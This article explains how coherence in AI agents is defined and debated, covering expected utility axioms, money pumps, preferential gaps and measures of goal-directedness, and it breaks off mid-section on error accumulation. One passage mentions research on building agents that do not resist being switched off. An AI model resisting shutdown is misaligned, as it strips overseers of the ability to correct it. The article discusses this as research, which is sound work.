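# Coherence in AI agents, and the case for variance in the search for large benefits

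## What does it mean for an AI agent to be coherent?

In research on artificial intelligence, coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit together and serve the same ends. Engineers care about it because an assistant that loses track of what it is doing halfway through a job is not much use. People who worry about advanced AI care about it because many of their arguments concern a system that pursues the wrong goal steadily and competently, and a system that kept undermining its own efforts would be less frightening. Variance matters because some valuable things, such as a new drug or a proof, tend to be found only after many different attempts, most of which fail, so an agent that does the same sensible thing every time may never find them.

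"Coherence" has at least four meanings in these discussions, and an agent can be coherent in one sense but not another. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the word to mean different things.

### The basic terms

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion back to the 1970s and finds that it persists at AI companies. OpenAI's definition covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces its answers piece by piece. Much of the theory of agents is older than language models, so a broader definition works better. An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes, in a way that tends to bring about some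 outcomes rather than others. This definition includes chess programs and, barely, thermostats.

The other terms are easier to follow with an example. Suppose a workshop that makes school furniture has a purchasing assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant compares suppliers, places orders and returns what the workshop does not need.

The assistant's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, such as "order screws when fewer than 500 are left". A policy can be partly random, such as "if two suppliers quote the same price, toss a coin". The assistant prefers one outcome to another if it would choose the first when it could have either, as when it takes oak over pine at the same price. A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, such as 10 for timber that arrives on time, 7 for timber a day late and 0 for no timber. Expected utility is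 the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If one supplier delivers on time in 60% of cases and otherwise not at all, an order there has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. An order from a second supplier, who always delivers a day late, has an expected utility of 7, so an agent that maximises expected utility picks the second supplier.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defines a goal-directed agent as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The important part is that it does so across many situations. *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (2022), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a tree branch. A gust of wind may snap the branch, but only if it happens to hit the right spot. A person who means to break it can find the tree blindfolded,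 hang from the branch, wiggle it loose or fetch a saw. The purchasing assistant is goal-directed in this sense if it finds another timber yard when its usual one closes.

Bias and variance are two parts of an error. Suppose a tabletop costs €100 and the assistant estimates the price several times. If the estimate is always €90, the error is all bias. If it is €80 half the time and €120 the other half, the average is right and the error is all variance. Most cases mix the two, and the squared bias and the variance add up to the mean squared error. For example, estimates that alternate between €100 and €120 average €110, which gives a squared bias of 100, a variance of 100 and a mean squared error of 200. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) apply this split to multiple-choice questions, where bias is a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer and variance is a tendency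 to pick different answers on different attempts. They call the share of a model's error that comes from variance its error-incoherence.

### Preference coherence

Preference coherence means that an agent's choices are consistent with one another, as defined by the axioms of expected utility theory. The best-known axiom is transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The preferences don't have to be wise, so an assistant that ranked suppliers alphabetically would count as coherent.

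An agent's preferences are incoherent if they form a circle. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of the preferences of language models, tests for such circles by improving an option slightly. Suppose A is a drill, A+ is the same drill at the same price with an extra year of warranty, and B is a rival brand's drill. If an assistant prefers A to B, A+ to A, and B to A+, no assignment of utilities can describe its preferences. The same idea applies to a series of increasingly better versions of an option. When compared with a fixed set of 30 other options, each version should be chosen more often than the one before it. The reason for the test is that people don't have much ground to trust an agent if its choice in one situation gives no clue to its choice in a very similar one.

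Say the purchasing assistant passes. Over hundreds of paired offers it ranks drills, glues and timbers without a single circle.

### Unity of purpose

In an ordinary week, the assistant orders 40 sheets of plywood on Monday because the price per sheet drops at 40. On Friday, following a separate instruction to keep the storeroom clear, it returns 25 of them and pays a €60 restocking fee. The discount on the 15 sheets it keeps is only €20, yet it does the same thing the next week.

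Each of these actions makes sense given the instruction that prompted it, but together they lose €40 a week. Unity of purpose is the degree to which an agent's parts and actions serve the same ends instead of undercutting one another, so assessing it means comparing what each action achieves with how the others affect that result. The assistant's preferences looked fine because it would always choose the lower of two prices for 15 sheets. On a strict reading, the plywood loop could also count as a failure of preference coherence, and the two meanings overlap, but a test that only offers the assistant pairs of options will never reveal the loop.

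People disagree about how much unity coherence requires. In a LessWrong debate about whether capable AI will be coherent, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn gave an admittedly vague description of a coherent entity as one that has no conflicting drives, does not want many things with unclear connections between them, and always acts for the same purposes. Another participant set a lower bar, replying that coherence is mostly about "not stepping on your own toes", meaning that you don't take an action that gets you strictly less of everything you want than some other available action would. Your wants can still be as varied as you like under this definition, and can include enough leisure to avoid burning out.

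The plywood loop fits neither description, but some cases fit only one. Someone who runs a bakery, sings in a choir and breeds tortoises, with nothing connecting the three, doesn't fit 1a3orn's description but does fit the other, as long as the activities don't interfere with each other.

*Coherence and Incoherence* (Risberg and Fogal, 2025), a philosophy paper that is not about AI, makes a case against the lower bar. It disputes the common assumption that a set of attitudes is coherent whenever it is not incoherent. Risberg and Fogal argue that this assumption misses the difference between attitudes that positively support each other and attitudes that are merely random and unrelated. If the purchasing assistant also counted passing buses, the two activities would never clash, but few people would call them a coherent pair. This difference matters a lot when judging whether everything an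 agent does pushes the world in one direction, though it may matter little when judging whether the agent wastes effort.

How coherent an agent seems also depends on what it is measured against. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post critical of the study by Hägele and colleagues, distinguished relative from absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well an agent coordinates its parts, compared with what small rearrangements of the same parts could achieve. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together. The commenter thought that Google is probably less coherent now, in the relative sense, than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. Similarly, an infant has perhaps five possible actions and directs them rather well towards food and sleep, while an adult misses many chances to do better.

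By this standard, the purchasing assistant does badly on relative coherence, because one small change, checking the storeroom rule before ordering, would stop the loss. A program that restocks a single vending machine may waste nothing and do very well, even though it could not equip a workshop as the assistant can.

The 2022 essay *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* had already drawn a similar distinction. Counting-down coherence starts from an ideally efficient agent and subtracts every kind of waste, such as undoing today what one did yesterday, or pushing and pulling a door handle at the same time. Counting-up coherence starts from a rock and adds skills, along with the ways they combine. For example, a construction crew digs trenches, pours concrete and nails up the frame, and most of these stages are useless as a home until the later ones are finished. The essay argues that the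 two kinds of coherence grow together, because a mind with more skills working in combination makes fewer errors. The Google example suggests the opposite. Both views rest on judgments about cases rather than measurements, and quite possibly both are right about different systems. The distinction does show that "AI systems are becoming more coherent" and "AI systems are a mess" can both be true, if the first is about absolute coherence and the second about relative coherence.

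People who try to measure coherence have conflated such things too. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who later co-wrote the "Hot Mess" study, surveyed people's judgments of coherence using three guiding questions: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour matches a self-consistent set of goals, and how free the entity is of self-undermining behaviour. Another commenter under the critical post observed that the first two questions suggest something with a simple, definite aim, which is largely why a thermostat ranks as more coherent than Google. The third concerns conflict between an entity's parts, and an agent with very convoluted values could do well on it.

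### Is coherence part of being an agent?

So far we have treated coherence as a quality that agents have to varying degrees. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that an account of what an agent is should include coherence.

His argument begins with two views of what it means for a system to have goals. For an instrumentalist, a system has a goal if it displays the right pattern of behaviour. The standard example is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat a thing as if it had beliefs and desires because this lets us predict what it will do. A realist also requires internal states that represent the goal, and computations that use them.

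An instrumentalist view of agency guarantees some coherence, because if the assistant's orders and returns formed no sensible pattern, there would be no goals to ascribe to it. Realism doesn't guarantee this, since an engineer might find one internal state in the assistant that represents cheap plywood and another that represents a clear storeroom, each with competent planning attached, without learning whether the two work together. Shea concludes that a realist account of agency has to explicitly include mechanisms that promote coherence.

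Shea gives a human example in *Representation and Agency*, his summary of the paper. A man at a buffet wants both food and status, and his friends will think less of him if he gorges himself. He has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way. If he sacrifices status for food at one moment and does the opposite shortly after, he undermines himself, however cleverly he calculates each time.

An agent that weighs its goals differently from one choice to the next can end up with less of each than it could have had. Suppose a purchasing assistant pays €50 on Tuesday to get an order one day sooner, then on Wednesday accepts a two-day delay on another order to save €10. Neither choice is absurd by itself. But if it had waited the extra day for Tuesday's order and paid the €10 on Wednesday's, it would have spent €40 less and lost one day instead of two.

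Shea adds that as the mechanisms that choose and control a system's behaviour become more complex, one action can undermine the aim of another in more ways, so the system has a greater need for coherence mechanisms. Engineers can design these or produce them through training.

The self-defeating assistant is arguably still an agent, only a bad one, just as a car with a slipping clutch is still a car. Shea's version of the claim allows for this, because he treats agency as a matter of degree, with coherence mechanisms as one of its several dimensions, and grants that substantial incoherence is normal in human beings. It seems clear that a system that cannot keep its trade-offs steady will achieve less of everything. But the fact that complex agents need coherence is no assurance that making a system more capable will provide it.

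### Long-task coherence

Long-task coherence is an agent's ability to keep each action in a long run aimed at the original task until that task is done. The agent fails if it forgets a constraint, repeats finished work or drifts into a different job.

A related term is "temporal coherence", which Lassiter and Bent list as one of five dimensions on which a system can be more or less agentic. They describe it as the ability to stay logically consistent across memory, context and intent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review drawing on 21 scholarly works, credits Bent with coining the term in 2025 and ties it closely to memory.

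The model in a language model agent keeps no record from one call to the next, as *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) explains. Software around the model has to feed the history back in as text. If that text is incomplete or garbled, the agent may lose or reverse an earlier decision.

Suppose the workshop now asks its assistant to equip a second building, with 48 orders over six weeks and a budget of €30,000. On the first day, the workshop tells the assistant that every machine must run on the building's ordinary single-phase power. The assistant keeps notes and reads them before each order. Order 41 is a bandsaw, and the assistant buys one with a single-phase motor. It finishes the job within budget and passes. If the power rule had dropped out of the notes, the assistant might have bought an excellent saw that the building could not run,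 and an inspector who saw only order 41 would have found nothing wrong with it.

Lassiter and Bent collect several ways to score such failures. One is the loop rate, which is 1 minus the number of distinct actions or states divided by the number of steps, so a run of 50 steps with 40 distinct actions scores 0.2. Another measures how many of the steps that depend on an earlier fact use it correctly. A proposed pass mark for this falls from 95% on tasks of two or three steps to 70% on tasks of eight or more, though eight steps is few for a job with 48 orders.

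Meanwhile, the plywood loop can continue in the first building, because long-task coherence concerns one task at a time, and the loop comes from the interaction of two standing instructions that no single task contains.

### Cross-sample consistency

The remaining meaning is cross-sample consistency, the degree to which a model's answers are compatible when we start it afresh, say, ten times and ask it the same question each time. This meaning doesn't involve time or conflicting goals.

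The workshop asks whether a certain glue meets the fire rules for school furniture, and the assistant answers yes in seven runs and no in three. The assistant fails here, since at least three of the answers are wrong and a manager who asked only once would not know there was a problem. Perrier and Bennett point out that language models draw each next piece of text from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different answers, as can a slight change of wording. They see this as a threat to agency itself, and ask whether a set-up that gives quite different results from one run to the next contains a lasting agent at all or just produces random output. That inference needs some care, because a policy may be random by design, in which case one unchanging rule can produce all ten differing runs.

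Consistency of results is also different from consistency of method. Lassiter and Bent describe an agent that handles returns for an online shop. It can confirm that the item has arrived, restock it and refund the customer. If the agent takes all three steps on some attempts and only pays the refund on others, it is inconsistent in the type of action. It may also take the same steps in a different order. The order matters if something interrupts the agent halfway, because if it paid first, the customer has the money and nobody has checked for the item.

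None of this measures how well the agent performs. Lassiter and Bent describe a measure of outcome consistency that scores each run 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, divides the variance of these scores by 0.25, the largest value it can take over many runs, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that succeeds half the time gets 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten gets 0.64. An agent that always fails gets 1, the same as one that always succeeds.

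Suppose the workshop replaces the assistant's glue check with a program that returns "compliant" for every product, including those that burn. Asked about a forbidden glue a thousand times, it gives the same wrong answer every time. Its error is all bias and no variance, so it is perfectly consistent but useless. In one way it is worse than the assistant, whose seven-to-three split could at least alert anyone who asked more than once. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raised this objection to using error-incoherence as a measure of coherence: a broken model that ignores its input and always returns the same answer is rated extremely coherent. In the discussion that followed, a member of the "Hot Mess" paper's team agreed that the word had caused confusion and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The same reply distinguished this from two other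 things people might mean by coherence, namely how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent with one another.

Inconsistency isn't always a fault, either. Another commenter under the post pointed to games in which the best strategy is to randomise. A player who follows it will act differently in identical situations, and would play worse by always choosing the same action.

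## Do the theorems of rational choice show that capable agents become coherent?

The theorems alone do not show that capable agents become coherent. They prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. To predict anything about advanced AI from this, we must also assume that the AI will satisfy the axioms, and that its preferences will be about the state of the world rather than, say, its own movements. Nearly all of the dispute is about those two assumptions.

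### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is any option that leads to certain outcomes with known probabilities. An order from a timber supplier who delivers on time in 60% of cases is a lottery, and so, as a limiting case, is a guaranteed delivery. The axioms apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z:

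- Completeness: the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both hold, it is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z", for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
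- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z. Both gambles must give X and Z some chance.

Under independence, an assistant that prefers oak to pine must also prefer a 50% chance of oak to a 50% chance of pine, if the alternative in both cases is no timber. Continuity rules out treating an outcome as so terrible that no gain could justify even the tiniest risk of it.

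According to the theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that reproduces its preferences in the following way. For a lottery X that yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, o₂ with probability p₂ and so on, let

EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

The agent then likes X at least as much as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

The numbers come from the agent's own choices. The purchasing assistant's scale gives 10 to timber on time and 0 to no timber. If the assistant is indifferent between late timber and a gamble with a 70% chance of timber on time and a 30% chance of none, late timber gets a 7. The 10 and the 0 are arbitrary. If we doubled every utility or added a million to each, the new numbers would describe the same agent.

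So a utility function summarises preferences that the agent already has. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, yet ten numbers are enough to describe every choice. "Maximise expected utility" is therefore odd advice, because an agent that satisfies the axioms already does so and one that violates them has no such function to maximise.

The argument that an agent will be harmed if it violates the axioms relies on money pumps, because the theorem does not imply this.

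### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay €1 for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with C and €100. A trader sells it B for C and €1, then A for B and €1, then C for A and €1. The agent now has C again and €97. After 33 rounds it has €1 left.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example of this kind and then warns that the simple version has a serious flaw, which is that the agent never looks ahead. If the agent knows all three offers in advance, it can work out before the second trade that taking A will lead it to take the third offer too and end up with C, €3 poorer. If it stops now, it keeps B and has paid only €1. It prefers B to C, so it stops after the first trade.

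Philosophers have therefore looked for money pumps that work even on an agent that foresees every offer. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) gives one for each of the four axioms, as arguments about what rationality requires. Writers on AI safety have mostly used money pumps instead to predict what advanced AI will be like.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, makes the best-known case of this kind in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). It relies on the idea of a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it gives the agent more of something it wants and no less of anything else. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

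1. If no utility function and set of probabilities can account for an agent's choices, the agent is following a dominated strategy.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies, or at least none that humans could notice.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI will look to humans as if it were maximising expected utility.

An example with fruit shows why avoiding dominated choices is supposed to lead an agent to assign consistent numerical values to its options. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange. No relative value of apples and oranges is consistent with all three trades. If she had not traded, she would have 3 more apples and the same number of oranges, so the trades were a mistake however much she likes oranges.

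Yudkowsky also discusses the Allais paradox, a well-known violation of independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, and most prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second pair of gambles is the first pair with every chance of winning halved, so an agent that satisfies independence must choose the same way in both.

A switch and a coin toss can turn this into a loss. The switch selects the $1 million gamble or the $5 million gamble, and the toss determines whether the person gets to play. Before the toss, the person has a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, depending on the switch, and pays a cent to set it to $5 million. If the person gets to play, the $1 million becomes certain, and the person pays another cent to set the switch back.

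Here too, someone who expects to switch back can avoid being exploited by leaving the switch alone, or by setting it once and sticking to that. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues more generally that agents can drop independence without becoming irrational or exploitable, and that several established alternatives to expected utility theory do this.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is more careful than many summaries of it. He notes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, that his examples are not proofs, and that coherence places no limit on what an agent values. He also says that the real argument for the first step is a result in statistics, Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he doesn't know how to reduce to a simple demonstration.

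### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems cited for the first step and found that none establishes it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Neither does Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they only constrain degrees of belief. The complete class theorem connects dominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

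Satisfying the axioms may not be enough to avoid dominated choices. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* presents a proof that Savage's axioms conflict with a strict dominance principle when there are infinitely many possible states of the world. It is unclear how much this matters for real agents.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. An agent that has to choose between two options can still lack a preference between them, in one of two ways. If it is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one makes it prefer that pot. But an agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

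A money pump can exploit an agent with gaps. A is the egg with a dollar, A− is the egg alone, and B is the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of the others. It can take A now, or pass it up and then choose between B and A−. It might pass up A, since it doesn't prefer A to B, and then take A−, since it doesn't prefer B to A−. It would then have the egg without the dollar when it could have had both.

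The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it has turned down A, this rule forbids A−, so it takes B. Following the rule doesn't leave it worse off by its own preferences, because it never preferred A− to B. Its preferences still have the gap, so no utility function represents them.

Thornley argues that the rule can't force the agent to act against its preferences in any other case, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming and that it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent passes up A and then faces a choice between Y and Z. It would only have passed up A if at least one of these, say Z, was no worse than A. If Y is worse than A, the rule excludes Y and leaves Z. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then it would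 prefer A to Y and Y to Z, and so by transitivity A to Z, which contradicts Z being no worse than A.

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

Gustafsson objected in the comments under Thornley's post that once the agent has passed up A, nothing it can still get is better than A−, and he asked why the agent should care about what it could have had. His book defends the underlying principle that a choice should depend only on what an agent can still reach. He added that the wish to avoid money pumps can't justify the rule on its own, since an agent could avoid them just as well by having complete preferences.

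Thornley answered that he was disputing a prediction about advanced AI, not a claim about what rationality requires. This seems right. If complete preferences and Thornley's rule both prevent the loss, knowing that an AI avoids such losses doesn't tell us which it has. Gustafsson may still be right about which is more rational, but that would matter for the prediction only if we had some reason to expect AI systems to be rational in his sense.

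Other commenters disagreed about whether completeness is realistic. One found it quite reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system without it. Another called it crazy, since working out a preference takes time and computation, and no real agent has enough of either to do it for every pair of options. Filling in missing preferences carelessly could also create circular ones, because the choices may be arbitrary. A third asked who would money-pump a superintelligence, given how contrived most of the pumps are.

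People, at least, seem to manage with incomplete preferences. In an experiment on choice under uncertainty, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025, *Difficult Decisions*) found that when choices conflict with expected utility, even flexible models of complete preferences often can't explain them. They attribute the results partly to indifference and hedging, and partly to a real inability to rank the options.

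### Would an agent close its own gaps?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent would do better without gaps in its preferences, even if those gaps are harmless in principle. Wentworth had earlier argued that incomplete preferences are not inherently faulty, but he changed his mind.

They treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, John and David share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. So John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair can then be stuck with mushroom when the only route to pepperoni goes through anchovy.

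John and David can remedy this with a contract. Suppose that on 10 evenings they hold mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on 20 other evenings they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni. John gives up his veto, so all 10 mushroom pizzas become anchovy. David gives up his with a probability of one half, so on average 10 of the 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. On average, they end up with the same number of anchovy pizzas, but with 10 pepperoni pizzas in place of the 10 mushroom ones, which both of them prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind in its preferences has an incentive to commit itself to complete preferences, and that only a utility maximiser cannot improve its position in this way.

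They present the argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they have to agree about which offers are likely to come. Thornley replied in the comments that the argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which the agent compares each offer with what it has now and lets any member veto it. Such an agent follows dominated strategies, but an agent with a better rule doesn't.

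Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports this with theorems. His agents follow a rule similar to Thornley's, under which a plan has to hold up against the plans that were available at the start as well as those still open. They avoid dominated strategies however large or complicated the decision tree is. Petersen had a practical motive, since Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build agents that don't resist being switched off.

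As a side effect of the rule, an agent that has turned down A treats B as better than A−, though it had no such preference before. The more options it has turned down, the more of its later choices the rule may settle, so an agent with a long history could end up acting much as if its preferences were complete. Critics have also pointed out that if engineers can build an agent with gaps in its preferences and a special rule, they can probably build one with complete preferences and no special rule, which is often simpler. That may be the best reason to expect complete preferences in practice, but it is a guess about engineering and doesn't depend on dominated strategies.

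Gambles raise a separate difficulty for agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Whichever way the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, so the right box seems permissible. But the left box offers the same chances of the egg and the album, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rationality requires the agent to prefer the left box. So an agent with gaps still faces constraints, even if they don't require its preferences to fit a utility function.

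### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that even if an advanced AI satisfied all four axioms, we could not infer anything from that about what it would do.

Any policy maximises some utility function, even the policy of a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Let h be the entire history of the world so far and a an action. The utility U(h, a) is 1 if the robot's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The robot scores 1, the highest possible score, at every step, so it maximises U. The same construction works for a chess champion, a thermostat or an agent that pays €3 to get back the item it started with.

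The money pump seemed to prove otherwise because it assumed that the agent cared only about which item it held and how much money it had. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't money-pumped the traveller, who wanted the trip.

If preferences concern only momentary states of the world, such as being at home, then paying to go in a circle is a mistake. But so is every holiday, because the traveler pays to end up back at home. Allowing preferences about whole histories makes holidays reasonable, but it no longer rules out any behavior. A useful prediction needs a restriction somewhere between these two, and the axioms don't supply it.

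A common reply is that developers reward AI systems for results, so training should weed out a system that values going in circles for its own sake. This is plausible, and Shah has said that on balance he agrees that superintelligent AI will probably care about things. But then the prediction comes from a claim about how people train AI, which needs its own evidence.

Another reply is to limit which utility functions count. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that behaviour is goal-directed when a utility function describes it more briefly than a direct description would. "Tries to checkmate" is much shorter than a list of a chess program's moves in every position. The utility function for the twitching robot contains the robot's whole policy, so it is no shorter than a direct description.

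### Grace's case for a push towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function, but maintains that the theorems are still informative. Even if coherence makes no behaviour logically impossible, as Shah argues, it could make some behaviour much more likely, and forecasts are about probability.

She also argues that an agent can look coherent from outside without being so. For example, two couples might each be sitting in a parked car. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other couple disagrees about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably move once the couple settles its disagreement. Similarly, a twitching robot with conflicting preferences may stop twitching if it can change them.

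Her more realistic case is an assistant that signs its user up for a gym. It agrees to a membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 would have bought. If the assistant actually wants a good membership and money for its user, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change, even though an outsider could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence.

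Grace thinks that changes of this kind usually make an agent more goal-directed. An agent that trades anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of trades. The changed agent wants much the same things as before and wastes less in pursuing them. The pressure to change could come from the agent itself, from developers who want a more successful product, or from competition with more coherent agents.

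AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists what must be true before an agent reforms itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, the likely loss must be large enough to bother about, and the agent must treat that loss as a reason to change. According to the page, the pressure to become coherent may, for all anyone knows, often be too weak to matter. Humans, for example, still fall for the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

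In the comments under Grace's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that there is a more basic problem, because nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. If utility depends only on behaviour, Shah's objection applies. If it depends on preferences inside the agent, someone has to say what those are, and Grace's tentative definition relies on behaviour again. Ngo compared utility to health points in video games. One could prove theorems about health points in games, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that real people have health points.

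Daniel Kokotajlo, a fellow commenter, thought the analogy supported the concept of utility. He argued that it would be a great advance if someone proved that doctors should sort casualties by a number that behaved like health points. Ngo agreed that health points might help with sorting casualties. But he thought a doctor who set out to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about livers, and that people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities make a similar mistake.

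In a friendlier reply, Shah said that Grace had misunderstood which claim he was arguing against, and the two then worked out where they agreed. An agent weakly has goals if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that coherence arguments give an agent that weakly has goals a reason to have them strongly, though neither he nor Grace knew how powerful the effect is. He disputed the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all. He could imagine a superintelligent expert system that didn't care about anything, and he thought it at best questionable whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything.

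That exchange leaves the theorems a modest role in explaining why an agent that already has preferences might become more consistent in pursuing them. Finding out whether capable AI systems have such preferences requires testing the systems themselves. Whether the systems need such preferences depends on the work people give them.

### Counting the goals that a policy would serve

Shah's objection works because one contrived utility function is enough to make a policy count as coherent. Uniform reward sampling is an attempt to fix this by considering how many utility functions favour the policy.

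It starts with a small artificial world, consisting of a set of states and the moves between them. A policy fixes one action for each state. A program assigns every move a random reward between −1 and 1, finds a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, and repeats this with new rewards. The coherence of a policy π is then

C(π) = P(π arises from optimising a random reward) / P(π arises from picking a policy at random)

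A policy with a coherence of 4 is four times as likely to come from optimisation as from blind choice.

A world with two rooms can be worked out by hand. In each room the agent can stay or move to the other, so there are four policies, and a random pick has a 25% chance of choosing each one. If the agent cares about distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones, "go to the left room and stay there" is the best policy for about 35% of random rewards, as is the equivalent policy for the right room. "Keep moving back and forth" is best for about 29%. "Stay wherever you happen to be" is almost never best, because one room nearly always gives more reward than the other. Dividing these percentages by 25% gives coherence values of about 1.4, 1.4, 1.2 and 0.

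The agent that never looks for the better room comes out as incoherent, which seems right. The agent that paces back and forth endlessly comes out as mildly coherent, because the rewards are for moves, and sometimes both moves between the rooms have high rewards. If the rewards were for being in a room, pacing would never be the best policy and its coherence would drop to 0. As with the trip to Paris, someone still has to decide what an agent could reasonably want before the method can measure its coherence.

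The experiments used worlds with ten states and four actions in each state, one of which always left the agent where it was. Each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 10%. Such a world has 4¹⁰ policies, or just over a million, so random sampling would rarely produce a particular one. The researchers instead generated half of their policies by optimisation and half at random, and trained a classifier to distinguish them. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of having come from optimisation, the policy's coherence is p / (1 − p), so a probability of 80% means a coherence of 4.

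The main experiments also varied how many moves carried any reward. Most real goals don't assign a separate value to every possible move, so this variant favours policies that serve simpler goals.

The best single clue to whether a policy came from optimisation was the number of states in which it stayed put forever. Policies with more of these states were less likely to be optimised. The next best clue was the number of onward moves available from the states the policy reached, with more moves making optimisation more likely. How far a policy travelled before settling into a loop helped somewhat less. Combining the clues improved accuracy by only about one to four percentage points, and a neural network did no better than a simple statistical model.

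These findings fit the intuition that a goal-directed agent explores until it finds somewhere good and avoids getting stuck on the way. But the clues worked in worlds with a particular structure. When the researchers made the results of actions random, the best policies for different rewards were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so the classifier had little information to use. The classifier also failed to distinguish policies optimised for sparse rewards from those optimised for rewards on every move, so the experiments give little evidence that the method detects simple goals.

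The basic definition counts a policy only if it is exactly optimal, and no real agent's policy is. The researchers suggest counting nearly optimal policies as well, but even then the calculation is infeasible for most realistic environments. A high score in these worlds means that an agent reaches places with high rewards, which it could do without changing the world on a large scale.

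## Why do agents need coherence to complete long tasks?

Agents need coherence on long tasks because small errors add up. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will usually fail at a job of a few hundred steps, unless something catches its mistakes. People who accept this still disagree about whether the agent itself must have a unified set of aims.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a task fails with probability e, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of T steps with probability

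P(success) = (1 − e)^T

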